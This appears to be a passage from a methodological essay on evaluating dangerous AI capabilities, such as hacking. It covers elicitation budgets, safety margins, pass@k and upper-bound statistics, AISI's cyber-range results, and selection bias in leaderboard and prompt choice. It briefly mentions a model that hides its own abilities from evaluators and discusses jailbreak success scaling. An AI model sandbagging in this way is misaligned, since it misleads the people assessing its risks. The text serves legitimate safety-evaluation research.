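For the hacking case, an evaluator might combine four prompts with three scaffolds and run each of the twelve configurations five times on each of 20 development tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs. They would then improve the most promising configurations, choose one and run it ten times on each of 40 unseen tasks. The written plan should list the configurations and explain why the evaluator left out other obvious ones. A list copied from the previous evaluation may not suit a new model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with one of METR's two usual scaffolds, and GPT-5 did better with the other.

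The plan also has to set a budget for each run. In its protocol, METR recommends spending at least twice what a human would cost for the same task. It advises against going much higher because an agent that costs far more than a human can't compete economically, and because agents at the time made poor use of much larger budgets. The first reason doesn't apply to a criminal who can't hire a human expert at any price and might pay twenty times as much for an agent. The second no longer holds as well for tasks like The Last Ones.

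Cunningham (2026) argues in *Metrics of Agent Ability* that the agent and any human it is compared with should know their budget and how the evaluator will score them, because someone with a week to work would choose a different strategy from someone with a day. Anthropic's 2023 policy let evaluators end a run early if the model was clearly failing to make progress. This saves money, but the plan should define "clearly failing" in advance. Otherwise, the evaluator can decide during the test which runs get a full chance.

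A common rule is to stop when the score levels off. As Cunningham points out, this rule gives no stopping point if the score never levels off. Luck can also make a score seem to level off. Suppose each configuration gets 100 runs, and a change to the scaffold raises the true success rate from 30% to 36%. About a quarter of the time, the measured gain will be less than 2 points. An evaluator who stops after any gain that small would often abandon a useful line of work. METR's rule of working through the main causes of failure depends less on luck and more on the evaluator's judgement.

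The search also needs a final date, and the plan should state what the evaluator will conclude if scores are still rising then. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, ten days was not long enough to clear up the easily fixable failures, and small changes to the scaffold were still producing substantial gains. METR therefore could not confidently put an upper bound on what the model could do. A developer in that position can report the best score so far, but can't use it to show that the model is below a threshold.

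### A margin for what nobody tried

Even a thorough search leaves some configurations untested. Developers may also improve a model before they next evaluate it, and thieves may improve a stolen copy. METR therefore recommends adding a safety margin to the measured score.

An evaluator can choose the margin by measuring how much recent elicitation work has added and assuming that someone else could add as much again. METR's work on GPT-4 would give a margin of 8 percentage points. If Meta had added 8 points to its 5% score on the buffer overflow tests, it would have estimated 13%, but Naptime reached 71% on a single attempt. A margin chosen this way can cover the final refinements to a good set-up, but it is too small when the set-up is poor.

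Anthropic (2023) defined its margin in terms of effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that would have been needed to train a model without any improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold for its tests at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern, and it planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase. A model just below the threshold in one round could therefore reach at most two-thirds of the level of concern by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 for training to continue safely while the evaluators ran the tests.

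Most of this buffer was there to cover growth during training. To check whether it would also cover a better scaffold, an evaluator has to convert the scaffold's benefit into computing power. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel do this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training compute to get the same improvement. A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 2, discovered just before the next round of tests, would exceed the remaining factor of 1.5.

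To guard against this, Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. It treated a model as having reached the dangerous level if further work costing less than 1% of its original training could get it there. This second rule gives evaluators a rough budget for the search, since they should try whatever that sum could buy.

In 2026, Anthropic judged whether its models had reached CB-2 by considering the evidence more broadly. This avoids an uncertain conversion into computing power, but outsiders can check less than they could with a stated multiple.

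### How much effort is enough

A developer can object that the search has no natural end. Cunningham quotes earlier work on AlphaCode, a program-writing system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. Someone can always propose another scaffold or a larger budget, so a developer who had to test every proposal first could never claim that a model is below a threshold.

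When no program can check which answer is right, common methods of choosing between answers stop improving after several hundred samples, according to another study that Cunningham quotes. A novice looking for a working toxin plan may therefore gain little from making a million attempts instead of a few hundred. But this limit applies only to repeated attempts with one configuration, and a better configuration could still make each attempt more likely to work.

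A more general answer is that evaluators should match the effort the relevant attackers could make. Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of the evaluators with those of the people they stand in for. If a developer employs 100 full-time contractors to look for dangerous uses, they probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try, and each is probably more skilled. If these contractors can't get the model to do something, the terrorists probably can't either.

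The evaluator can express part of this comparison in money by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If each attempt at a network attack costs $1,000, a successful attack costs $10,000 on average at a 10% success rate and $1 million at a 0.1% rate. At the lower rate, an attacker with $50,000 could make 50 attempts and would have about a 5% chance of succeeding. If a hundred such attackers tried independently, about five would succeed, so the evaluator has to consider the combined budget of everyone who might try.

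Like Barnett and Thiergart's exception for human misuse, this reply is much weaker once outsiders have the model's weights, and it doesn't cover a model that hides its own abilities. As Redwood Research acknowledges, no team of contractors can match everyone who works on openly available models. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation when outsiders publish better methods and tighten its safeguards if necessary, but it can't do that with copies that other people hold.

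METR proposed a practical limit of about one month and $2 million for each evaluation. If a developer's own team can't find large gains in a month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will find them without a large effort. It adds that the team may have missed a simple trick through bad luck, and that general progress with AI agents may later make the same gains easy to find. A developer who runs ten such evaluations a year would spend about $20 million.

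If a developer finds the long search too expensive, METR's protocol allows it to treat the model as above the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards without running more tests. The search is necessary only if the developer wants to claim that the model doesn't need those safeguards.

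## Estimating success within k attempts, including when no run succeeds

Once evaluators have chosen a configuration and decided how many attempts an attacker could make, they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. They get a better estimate by making more than k runs and using all the results, including the failures, than by making k runs and checking whether any succeeds. If they run a single task only ten times to estimate pass@10, the second method gives either 0% or 100%, and another ten runs may give the opposite answer.

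### Counting sets of runs

Suppose the model makes 20 attempts at the hacking task and copies the protected file in 2 of them. The evaluator can ask what share of all the possible sets of ten runs, chosen from these 20, contain at least one success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, turned this idea into a formula. With n runs, of which c succeeded, the estimate of pass@k is

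1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, which here is 184,756. C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the failures, which is 43,758 for ten runs chosen from 18 failures. About 24% of the sets of ten therefore contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@10 is 76%.

Chen and colleagues warn that calculating pass@10 directly from the measured success rate of 10%, as 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%, gives a biased estimate. This method's estimates are too low on average because pass@10 rises steeply when the success rate is low and flattens out when it is higher. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and one evaluator measures 5% while another measures 15%. Their errors cancel when the success rates are averaged, but their pass@10 estimates are 40% and 80%, which average 60% instead of 65%. Over many tests of 20 runs each, the estimates would average about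 57%.

The formula is right on average over many tests, but it can be wrong in any one of them. If the true success rate is 10%, the correct pass@10 is 65%. An evaluator who sees 2 successes in 20 attempts would report 76%, while others might see one success and report 50%, or none and report 0%.

The estimate has no selection bias, even though it describes the best of ten attempts. The evaluator decided in advance to measure the chance of at least one success in ten, and every run counts towards the answer. More runs make the estimate more precise without pushing it upwards. Some evaluators instead mark a task as solved if any run succeeds, however many runs there are. If the model's true success rate is 3%, they will call the task solved in 26% of tests with ten runs and 78% of tests with fifty.

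Bias returns if the evaluator stops as soon as a run succeeds. With a true success rate of 10%, the measured rate (one success divided by the number of runs) would then average about 26%. This is another reason to fix the number of runs in advance. Bias also returns if the evaluator chooses a configuration by its results and reports its score from the same runs. Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tested GPT-Neo at three temperatures and reported the best result, although averaging over 164 programming problems limits how much luck could have raised the score.

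Trying several temperatures makes sense because the best setting depends on k. For one version of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to succeed. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for pass@1 and then calculates pass@100 from the same runs will understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

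The formula also assumes a perfect selector. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred, when the unit tests picked out a working program. It solved 44.5% when the researchers ignored the tests and chose, from each hundred programs, the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token. A user without the tests would have got less than a fifth of the gain shown by pass@100.

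### Why each task needs its own estimate

Because tasks differ in difficulty, as they did in the software-repair tests, evaluators have to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. Suppose a model has a 20% success rate on half of the tasks and no chance on the others. Ten attempts solve the easier tasks 89% of the time and never solve the harder ones, so the average pass@10 is about 45%. Applying the formula to the model's average success rate of 10% would give 65%, which is too high.

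The error can be large with real tasks too. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. A hundred attempts would almost always solve the first two but would solve the hardest only about 39% of the time, so the average pass@100 is 80%. Pooling the problems gives an average success rate of about 36%, which would make success within a hundred attempts look practically certain.

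Pooling exaggerates the danger in both examples, but a correct average can also hide it, because attackers who can choose their targets will choose the easier ones. In the example with two kinds of task, the correct average is 45%, but the model breaks into the easier networks 89% of the time.

Estimating each task separately requires enough runs on every task. AISI averages ten runs per capture-the-flag task for its older models and five for newer ones. Five runs per task can give a good average pass@1 when there are many tasks, but this method needs at least ten runs per task to estimate pass@10. With only five, the evaluator would have to assume something about how success rates differ between tasks.

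### Graded scores

The same reasoning works for graded scores, except that the evaluator averages the highest score in each possible set of k runs. The ordinary average is a poor guide to this best score. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two models can have the same average and very different chances of a rare, excellent result. One model might always score 50, while another scores 45 with 90% probability and 95 otherwise, which also averages 50. With ten attempts, the first model's best score is still 50, while the second's averages about 78.

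To estimate best-of-k, the evaluator sorts the n scores from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, xₙ. A given score xᵢ is the highest in a set of k runs when the set includes it and takes its other k − 1 members from the i − 1 scores below it. The estimate is therefore the sum, from i = k to i = n, of

xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k).

Suppose five runs score 20, 35, 40, 50 and 90, and the evaluator wants to estimate the best-of-2 score. There are ten possible pairs. The higher score is 90 in four of them, 50 in three, 40 in two and 35 in one. The estimate is the average of these higher scores, 62.5, which lies between the five runs' average of 47 and their maximum of 90. If every score is either 0 or 1, this method gives the same answer as the formula for pass@k.

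Best-of-k is an average, so it can be below a threshold that the model often reaches within k attempts. The second model has a best-of-10 of 78, but it has a 65% chance of reaching 90 at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator who wants to know whether anyone could reach a particular score should count each run as a pass or a fail at that score and estimate pass@k.

The bootstrap, which Google used in its RE-Bench test, estimates the same quantity by averaging the highest scores of many random sets of k runs. If no run can appear twice in a set, the result approaches the exact estimate above. Allowing duplicates makes the average too low. For pass-or-fail tasks, it reproduces the biased shortcut, so 2 successes in 20 runs would give 65% instead of 76% for k = 10.

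Either method helps only if the evaluator has many more than k runs. When n equals k, there is only one possible set, so the average is that set's maximum. Even when n is larger, the estimate can depend heavily on a single run, because the top-scoring run appears in a fraction k/n of the sets. Google drew sets of 16 from 24 long runs, so the best run determined the maximum in two-thirds of them. If that run had succeeded through a bug, the estimate would have been badly wrong.

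### Error bars

For a single task with a true success rate of 10%, the estimate of pass@10 has a standard deviation of 48 percentage points with 10 runs, 29 points with 20 runs and 12 points with 100 runs. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise. But chance also affects which tasks are chosen, and extra runs on the same tasks don't reduce that source of error.

Suppose the model that solves half of the tasks 20% of the time and the others never is tested on 40 tasks drawn at random from a much larger collection. Even if the evaluator knew each of the 40 tasks' pass@10 perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for the whole collection's average pass@10 would be about 45% plus or minus 14 points, and narrowing it would require more tasks. This uncertainty doesn't matter if the claim concerns only these 40 tasks, but a claim about hacking in general has to include it. Similar tasks also add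 less information than their number suggests, so ten tasks built around the same security flaw are closer to one task than to ten.

The formulas also assume that runs are independent, given the model's true success rate. A broken tool or an overloaded server can make a whole batch of runs fail together, and an accidental weakness in the test environment can make them all succeed. In an extreme case, 30 runs in three batches might provide no more information than three independent runs. Evaluators can reduce the problem by spreading runs over different days and machines, and can detect it by checking whether results vary more between batches than chance would explain.

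A real attacker's attempts may also depend on each other. Someone who reads the record of a failed attempt and adjusts the next prompt can succeed more often than pass@k estimates, because pass@k assumes the attempts are independent. An evaluator who expects this should build it into the configuration, for example by giving the model notes from its earlier attempts and counting the whole series as one run.

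### How success grows with more attempts

An evaluator can rarely make as many runs as a well-funded attacker, so it is useful to know how pass@k grows beyond the number of runs tested. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each extra attempt reduces it by the same proportion. At a 20% success rate, that chance is 11% after ten attempts and about one in five billion after a hundred.

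Averages over many tasks improve much more slowly than results on a single task. Earlier studies of mathematics problems and of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests) had found a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the remaining failures by the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests and found that failures on each one fell exponentially. The average fell more slowly because a few items had tiny success rates and stayed unsolved long after the others.

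In their notation, the negative logarithm of the average success rate is roughly a × k⁻ᵇ. When the success rate is high, this quantity is close to the share of tasks that remain unsolved. Ten times as many attempts reduce it to a tenth if b is 1, but only to half if b is 0.3. They prove that, for large k, the average follows such a law if the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ when p is close to zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means more of the tasks have success rates close to zero.

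Meta's Llama 3 8B did not fit the power law. Attackers jailbroke it on every request within the number of attempts allowed, and their failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the model had no group of very resistant requests to slow the decline in the average failure rate.

A score that has almost stopped rising is therefore only weak evidence for a developer's claim that a model is below a capability threshold. The tasks still unsolved after 30 attempts may include some the model can never do and some it would solve once in a thousand tries.

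### When every run fails

If no run succeeds, the pass@k formula gives 0% for every k up to the number of runs. This estimate is a poor basis for a safety claim, because a dangerous model can fail every run by chance. An upper confidence bound shows how high the success rate could plausibly be.

Suppose the true success rate is p. The chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

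p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When every run fails, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate per run is 26% after 10 runs, 9.5% after 30, and about 1% after 300. If the true rate were above the bound, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

Even a low upper bound on the success rate per attempt can allow a high pass@k. At a success rate of 9.5%, which 30 failures can't rule out, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The 95% upper bound on pass@k after n failures is 1 − 0.05^(k/n), so it depends only on the ratio of the attacker's attempts to the evaluator's runs. To show that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of success, the evaluator needs about 28 failed runs for every attempt the attacker can make. Ten attempts would require 285 failed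 runs, which would cost $285,000 at the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic allowed in 2023.

The 63% is a worst case that fits the data, not the most likely value. If the evaluator had considered every success rate between 0% and 100% equally likely before the test, the probability of at least one success in ten further tries would be 24% after 30 failures. That figure depends on the starting assumption, and would reasonably be lower for someone who had seen the model fail at much easier tasks and higher for someone who had seen its predecessor succeed. The upper bound doesn't require a starting assumption, so it is easier for a developer and a sceptical outsider to agree on.

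Combining failures across tasks can make the result look stronger than it is. If a model fails ten runs on each of 40 tasks, the 400 failures give an upper bound of about 0.75% on the average success rate, but the bound for any one task is still 26%. If one of the 40 seemingly impossible targets were actually easy, the average would hardly change, but an attacker might need only that target.

Even very rare successes can matter if someone can retrain the model. Ramasubramanian and colleagues developed a training method that gives more weight to rare, high-scoring attempts. In a maze-navigation test, it improved models that initially succeeded in only 0.01% of attempts, while standard methods failed. An evaluator who ran such a model 300 times would see no success 97% of the time. Mazes take little compute to run and are easy to score, so this is much weaker evidence about long network attacks.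 It does show that training may be able to build on a success rate far too low for an ordinary evaluation to detect.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that one model failed every run and two others succeeded in every run they completed. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), a model starts with access to the network but no login details, and must recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the company's research section.

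*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The same reasoning that gives an upper bound on the success rate of a model with no successes gives a lower bound for one with no failures. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this test is at least 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 out of 11 gives a lower bound of 76%. But leaving out unfinished runs can make a model look more reliable than it is. If GPT-6 Astra had started one more run that didn't finish, counting that run as a failure would reduce the lower bound to 66%.

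The upper bound on Sol's success rate depends on how many attempts it made, which neither Constantin nor Help Net Security reports. If Sol made 12 attempts, as many as GPT-6.2 Astra, its success rate could be as high as 22%, which would give an attacker with ten attempts a 92% chance of breaking in. If it made only five, its success rate could be as high as 45%.

AISI's results are much stronger evidence of a difference between the models than of any upper limit on Sol's success rate. Suppose Sol made only five attempts and failed them all, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the 12 successes and 5 failures had been distributed at random among the 17 runs, the chance of Astra getting every success would be about one in 6,000. The results therefore show a large difference in ability in this test, but a developer could not cite a handful of failures as proof that Sol is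 unable to break into such a network.

More runs could have given a much tighter bound. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. At that price, 300 runs with Sol would cost about $50,000, and if all of them failed, the upper bound would be about 1%. That many runs would also need a great deal of computing time, since the median run took 15.4 hours.

The headline figure of five hours is the best of several results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who started 12 runs at once and stopped when the first succeeded might expect to wait about that long. But because they couldn't know beforehand which run would be fastest, they would also have to pay for the other 11 up to that point, so the attack would cost roughly $600.

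None of these bounds accounts for mistakes in the test itself. A misconfigured router let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Every success may have depended on this mistake, in which case the 12 runs provide less evidence about a correctly built network than 12 independent successes would. If Sol's runs used the same router, its failures are slightly more informative, because it failed even with an easier starting position.

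AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human defenders responded to the attacks. However, Help Net Security notes that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. An upper bound calculated from Sol's failures would apply only to the configuration AISI used.

### Learning more from failures

An evaluator who can't do hundreds of runs can try to get more information from each one, for example by recording how far the model got. For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps, out of 32, that each model completed over ten runs. This distinguishes a model that gets stuck at the beginning from one that nearly finishes, even if neither completes the attack. But the average doesn't give the chance of finishing, because a single step near the end may be harder than all the earlier ones together.

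In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to estimate a model's success rate on a task from its partial progress. They divide the task into milestones, estimate the chance of passing each one with the earlier ones already complete, and multiply these chances. If a task has three milestones and the model passes each 20% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.8%. An evaluator who made 30 full runs would have a 79% chance of seeing no success. With 30 runs at each milestone, they would see about six successes per milestone and could estimate the overall rate.

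The multiplication is only correct if doing well at one stage doesn't make success at the next more likely. Suppose half of a model's runs begin with a good plan, which gives an 80% chance of passing each of three stages, and the rest begin with a plan that always fails. The model completes the whole task about 26% of the time. But if it has to choose a new plan at the start of every stage, it passes each stage 40% of the time, and the product is 6%, about a quarter of the true rate.

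*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) tested the method and found that it made estimates less variable but too low for many realistic tasks, because its assumptions don't fit how agents solve them. For example, an agent may find a route that skips a milestone.

Phuong and colleagues also proposed using expert help at difficult steps. The model generates several possible actions, an expert picks the most promising, and the evaluator lowers the estimated success rate to account for the help. If the expert picks one of ten actions at each of four steps, this correction assumes the model had a one-in-ten chance at each, or 0.01% overall. But if three of the ten would have worked each time, the chance is 0.8%, about 80 times higher. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated the success rate on every task they tested, and by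 more than the milestone method did.

Both methods therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is. A worrying estimate can still serve as an early warning, because it is probably not too high. A developer should not use a low estimate from either method as an upper bound, however precise it looks.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each of many prompts leads to a particular harmful behaviour. These probabilities may all be small, but the largest rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. The researchers extend this trend to predict the largest probability among many more prompts than they tested. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts, including for requests for help with dangerous chemistry.

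This method suits a developer who expects millions of users to send similar questions. It is less useful against an attacker who deliberately writes a kind of prompt missing from the test, because the trend describes only prompts like the ones tested. The method also needs measurable probabilities, which an evaluator can estimate quickly for short answers but which would take much longer to estimate for an attack that takes 15 hours per run.

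Researchers can also predict pass@k from the pattern of successes across tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the success rates, taking into account the number of tasks with no successes, and use it to calculate pass@k for more attempts. On artificial data with a known power law, this predicted the exponent b with roughly a tenth of the error of the usual method, which would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to do as well. On real data they showed only that the two methods roughly agree when there are plenty of runs, which is a weaker test.

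Kazdan and colleagues (2025) developed this approach further in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They model the varying success rates with a beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to describe success counts when each task has its own rate. They also give more of the available runs to the hardest tasks, which determine pass@k when k is large, and report more accurate predictions from limited data.

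These predictions depend on an assumption about success rates too small to measure. Suppose a model easily solves 50 of 100 tasks and fails all 30 runs on each of the other 50. If those 50 tasks are impossible for it, its pass@1,000 is 50%. If it instead succeeds 0.05% of the time on each, its pass@1,000 is about 70% and its pass@10,000 is nearly 100%. With that rate, it would still fail all 1,500 runs on the hard tasks 47% of the time, so the data fit both cases well, and only the assumed shape of the curve favours one over the other.

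If a model fails every run on every task, the best-fitting curve puts all the success rates at zero, and the method predicts that no number of attempts will help. So it can't replace the upper bound when a developer most wants to claim safety. For a model like Sol, which failed every run at a single long task, a record of how far each run got would be more useful. If the runs all stopped at the same obstacle, evaluators could test that step hundreds of times for much less than the cost of repeating the whole attack.

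## Correcting the score of the best prompt, scaffold or model version

The pass@k formulas assume that the evaluator chose a configuration before making the scored runs. When the evaluator uses those same runs to pick the best configuration, selection bias makes the winner's score too high on average.

The highest score is always at least as high as the score of the truly best configuration, and it is sometimes higher because another configuration scored higher by chance. On average, it therefore exceeds the best configuration's true rate. The winner's true rate can't be higher than the best configuration's, so the winning score overstates the winner's true rate on average.

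Suppose an evaluator gives each of 20 configurations 50 independent runs on the hacking task, and every configuration has a true success rate of 30%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected highest score is 30 + 1.87 × 6.5, or about 42%. Any one configuration has a 9% chance of scoring 40% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 83%.

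The bias grows quickly with the first few configurations and slowly after that. The best of 5 would average about 38%, and the best of 100 about 46%.

### What makes the bias smaller

Halving the bias takes four times as many runs. With 200 runs per configuration, the highest score would average 36%, and the search would take 4,000 runs instead of 1,000. Reducing the bias to one point would take more than 7,000 runs per configuration.

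Testing every configuration on the same tasks also reduces selection bias. Suppose the evaluator draws 50 tasks from a large collection and runs each configuration once on every task. Under every configuration, the model always fails the same half of the collection and solves each of the other tasks 60% of the time. The average score is still 30% and the standard error still 6.5 points. But if the draw includes many solvable tasks, all 20 scores rise together, which favors no configuration. Which configuration wins depends only on luck in solving the drawn tasks. That luck has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the highest score averages 39%. The luck of the draw still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

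The bias is also smaller when the configurations' true success rates differ widely. If one scaffold succeeds 80% of the time and the other 19 succeed 30% of the time, the better scaffold will almost always score highest, and its score will be nearly unbiased. Project Naptime reported a jump too large for luck to explain.

Smaller differences between configurations leave some bias. Suppose the 20 true rates follow a bell curve around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 6.5²), or about 11.9 points, and the highest score averages about 52%. Real differences account for 70% of the variance in the scores, so on average 70% of the winner's lead over the mean is real, and its true rate is about 46%. The bias is 6 or 7 points, roughly half what it was when all the configurations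 were equal.

### Two errors in opposite directions

In this second version of the example, the best of the 20 configurations has a true rate of about 49% on average, although it doesn't always get the highest score. The best of 100 similar configurations would have a true rate of about 55%. The reported 52% is therefore too high for the configuration that scored highest and too low for the best one a more persistent attacker might find.

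An evaluator who corrects only for selection bias can wrongly conclude that a model is below a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate. Correcting the raw score of 52% to 46% would put the model below the threshold, even though an attacker who tried 100 configurations would probably find one above it. The corrected score is accurate for the winning configuration, but a claim that the model is below the threshold also covers configurations that nobody tried.

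Leaving the score uncorrected as a rough safety margin is a poor solution because the upward error depends on how many runs each configuration had, while the downward error it is meant to offset depends on how well the evaluator searched. A careless search with few runs could produce a large upward error unrelated to what attackers might find. It is better to correct the winner's score and then add a separate margin for untested configurations.

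### Prompt selection in practice

Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find similar texts. Many also take a short instruction, and MTEB, a widely used set of benchmarks for these models, lets developers choose the instruction. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, had three language models write about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks. They ran six embedding models with all these instructions and compared the results with the scores reported on MTEB. For most of the models, the reported scores tended to be above the median across instructions.

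One would expect this pattern if developers reported whichever prompt had worked best during development. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that developers may do this without intending to game the benchmark. But developers may also know how to write better instructions for their own models than outsiders do, so the pattern doesn't prove selection.

Some reported scores were too low instead. The three BGE models used the same instruction for every task, which was to prepare the text "for searching relevant passages". On three tasks where this made little sense, such as classifying the sentiment of tweets, their reported scores fell in the lower tail of the distribution, so testing only the default instruction would have underestimated the models.

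Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also point out that a developer can gain up to 10 percentage points with almost no effort by trying a few prompts suited to the task. An embedding model gives practically the same output each time, so anyone who copies the winning prompt gets the same gain on the same data. The element of luck is the choice of data, because the prompt that scores highest on one set of tweets may not do so on the next.

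Social scientists face a similar choice when they use language models to label texts, for example by political ideology. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 such tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 points on average, and on some tasks the best prompt beat the average prompt by 5 points or more.

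Baumann and colleagues call the best-prompt result an optimistic scenario, because a researcher can find that prompt only with enough correct labels to compare the candidates. For a researcher without those labels, the average score over reasonable prompts is a better forecast. The same is true for an attacker choosing a prompt for a task whose results they can't check.

A large gap between the best and average prompt can reflect real differences between the prompts. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), several models rated the quality of 2,780 scientific articles using 58 similar prompts. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the correlation with an expert's ratings averaged 0.19 across prompts and reached 0.40 with the best one. If all 58 prompts had been equally good, the best would have scored only about 0.04 above the average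 by luck, so most of the gap came from differences in prompt quality.

However, the best prompts varied by model. The prompts that worked best for Google's Gemma 3 tended to work worst for a small version of ChatGPT. Averaging the ratings from all 58 prompts gave a higher correlation than the best single prompt for every model tested this way. This method requires answers that can be averaged, so it can't be used for tasks such as copying a protected file.

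### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Developers also choose between versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes between the two, and an 11-point lead to just under 52%.

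In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a developer tests several versions privately and publishes only the best score. In a sample of votes collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. In their simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer chose the best of several versions while the competitor submitted only one.

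To test the effect on the real leaderboard, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two margins overlap, so the scores give no evidence of different performance. This is right, since two equal models with these margins would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer who published only the higher score of the two identical copies would still have moved up the ranking without improving the model. With the same margins, the higher of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22.

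The size of the bias is more disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated how the highest score rises with the number of versions, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It calculated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes.

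LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is more credible for scores based on that many votes. The 22 points for identical copies reflect wider margins of error, so the two figures are compatible. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that differ in quality, and much of that gain would be a real improvement. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

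In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Aya-Vision model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so the higher-scoring version was probably better. Users benefit from the choice only if the developer releases that version, and Singh and colleagues say that nothing guarantees the released version is the one that earned the leaderboard score. LMArena says it publishes results only for publicly available models.

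After the criticism, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. It also argued that the bias disappears as fresh votes come in. This happens more slowly if the score still includes votes from the private test. With 2,000 of those votes and 2,000 fresh ones, half of the original bias remains.

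### Ways to correct the score

The table shows the approximate average result of several methods in the two versions of the example with 20 configurations and 50 runs each.

| Method | Extra runs | When every true rate is 30% | When true rates differ and the winner's is about 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the highest score | 0 | 42% | 52% |
| Rerun the winner and count only the new runs | 200 | 30% | 46% |
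| Shrink the scores towards their mean | 0 | 31% | 46% |
| Subtract a bootstrap estimate of the bias | 0 | 34% | 46% |
| Choose on half of the runs, score on the other half, and repeat | 0 | 30% | 44% |

**Rerunning the winner.** Suppose all 20 configurations have a true rate of 30%, and the winner succeeded in 21 of its 50 runs, or 42%. The evaluator runs it another 200 times and sees 62 successes, or 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 38%. This rerun would refute a claim that the configuration succeeds at least 40% of the time. Such a drop is normal and doesn't mean that anyone cheated in the first round.

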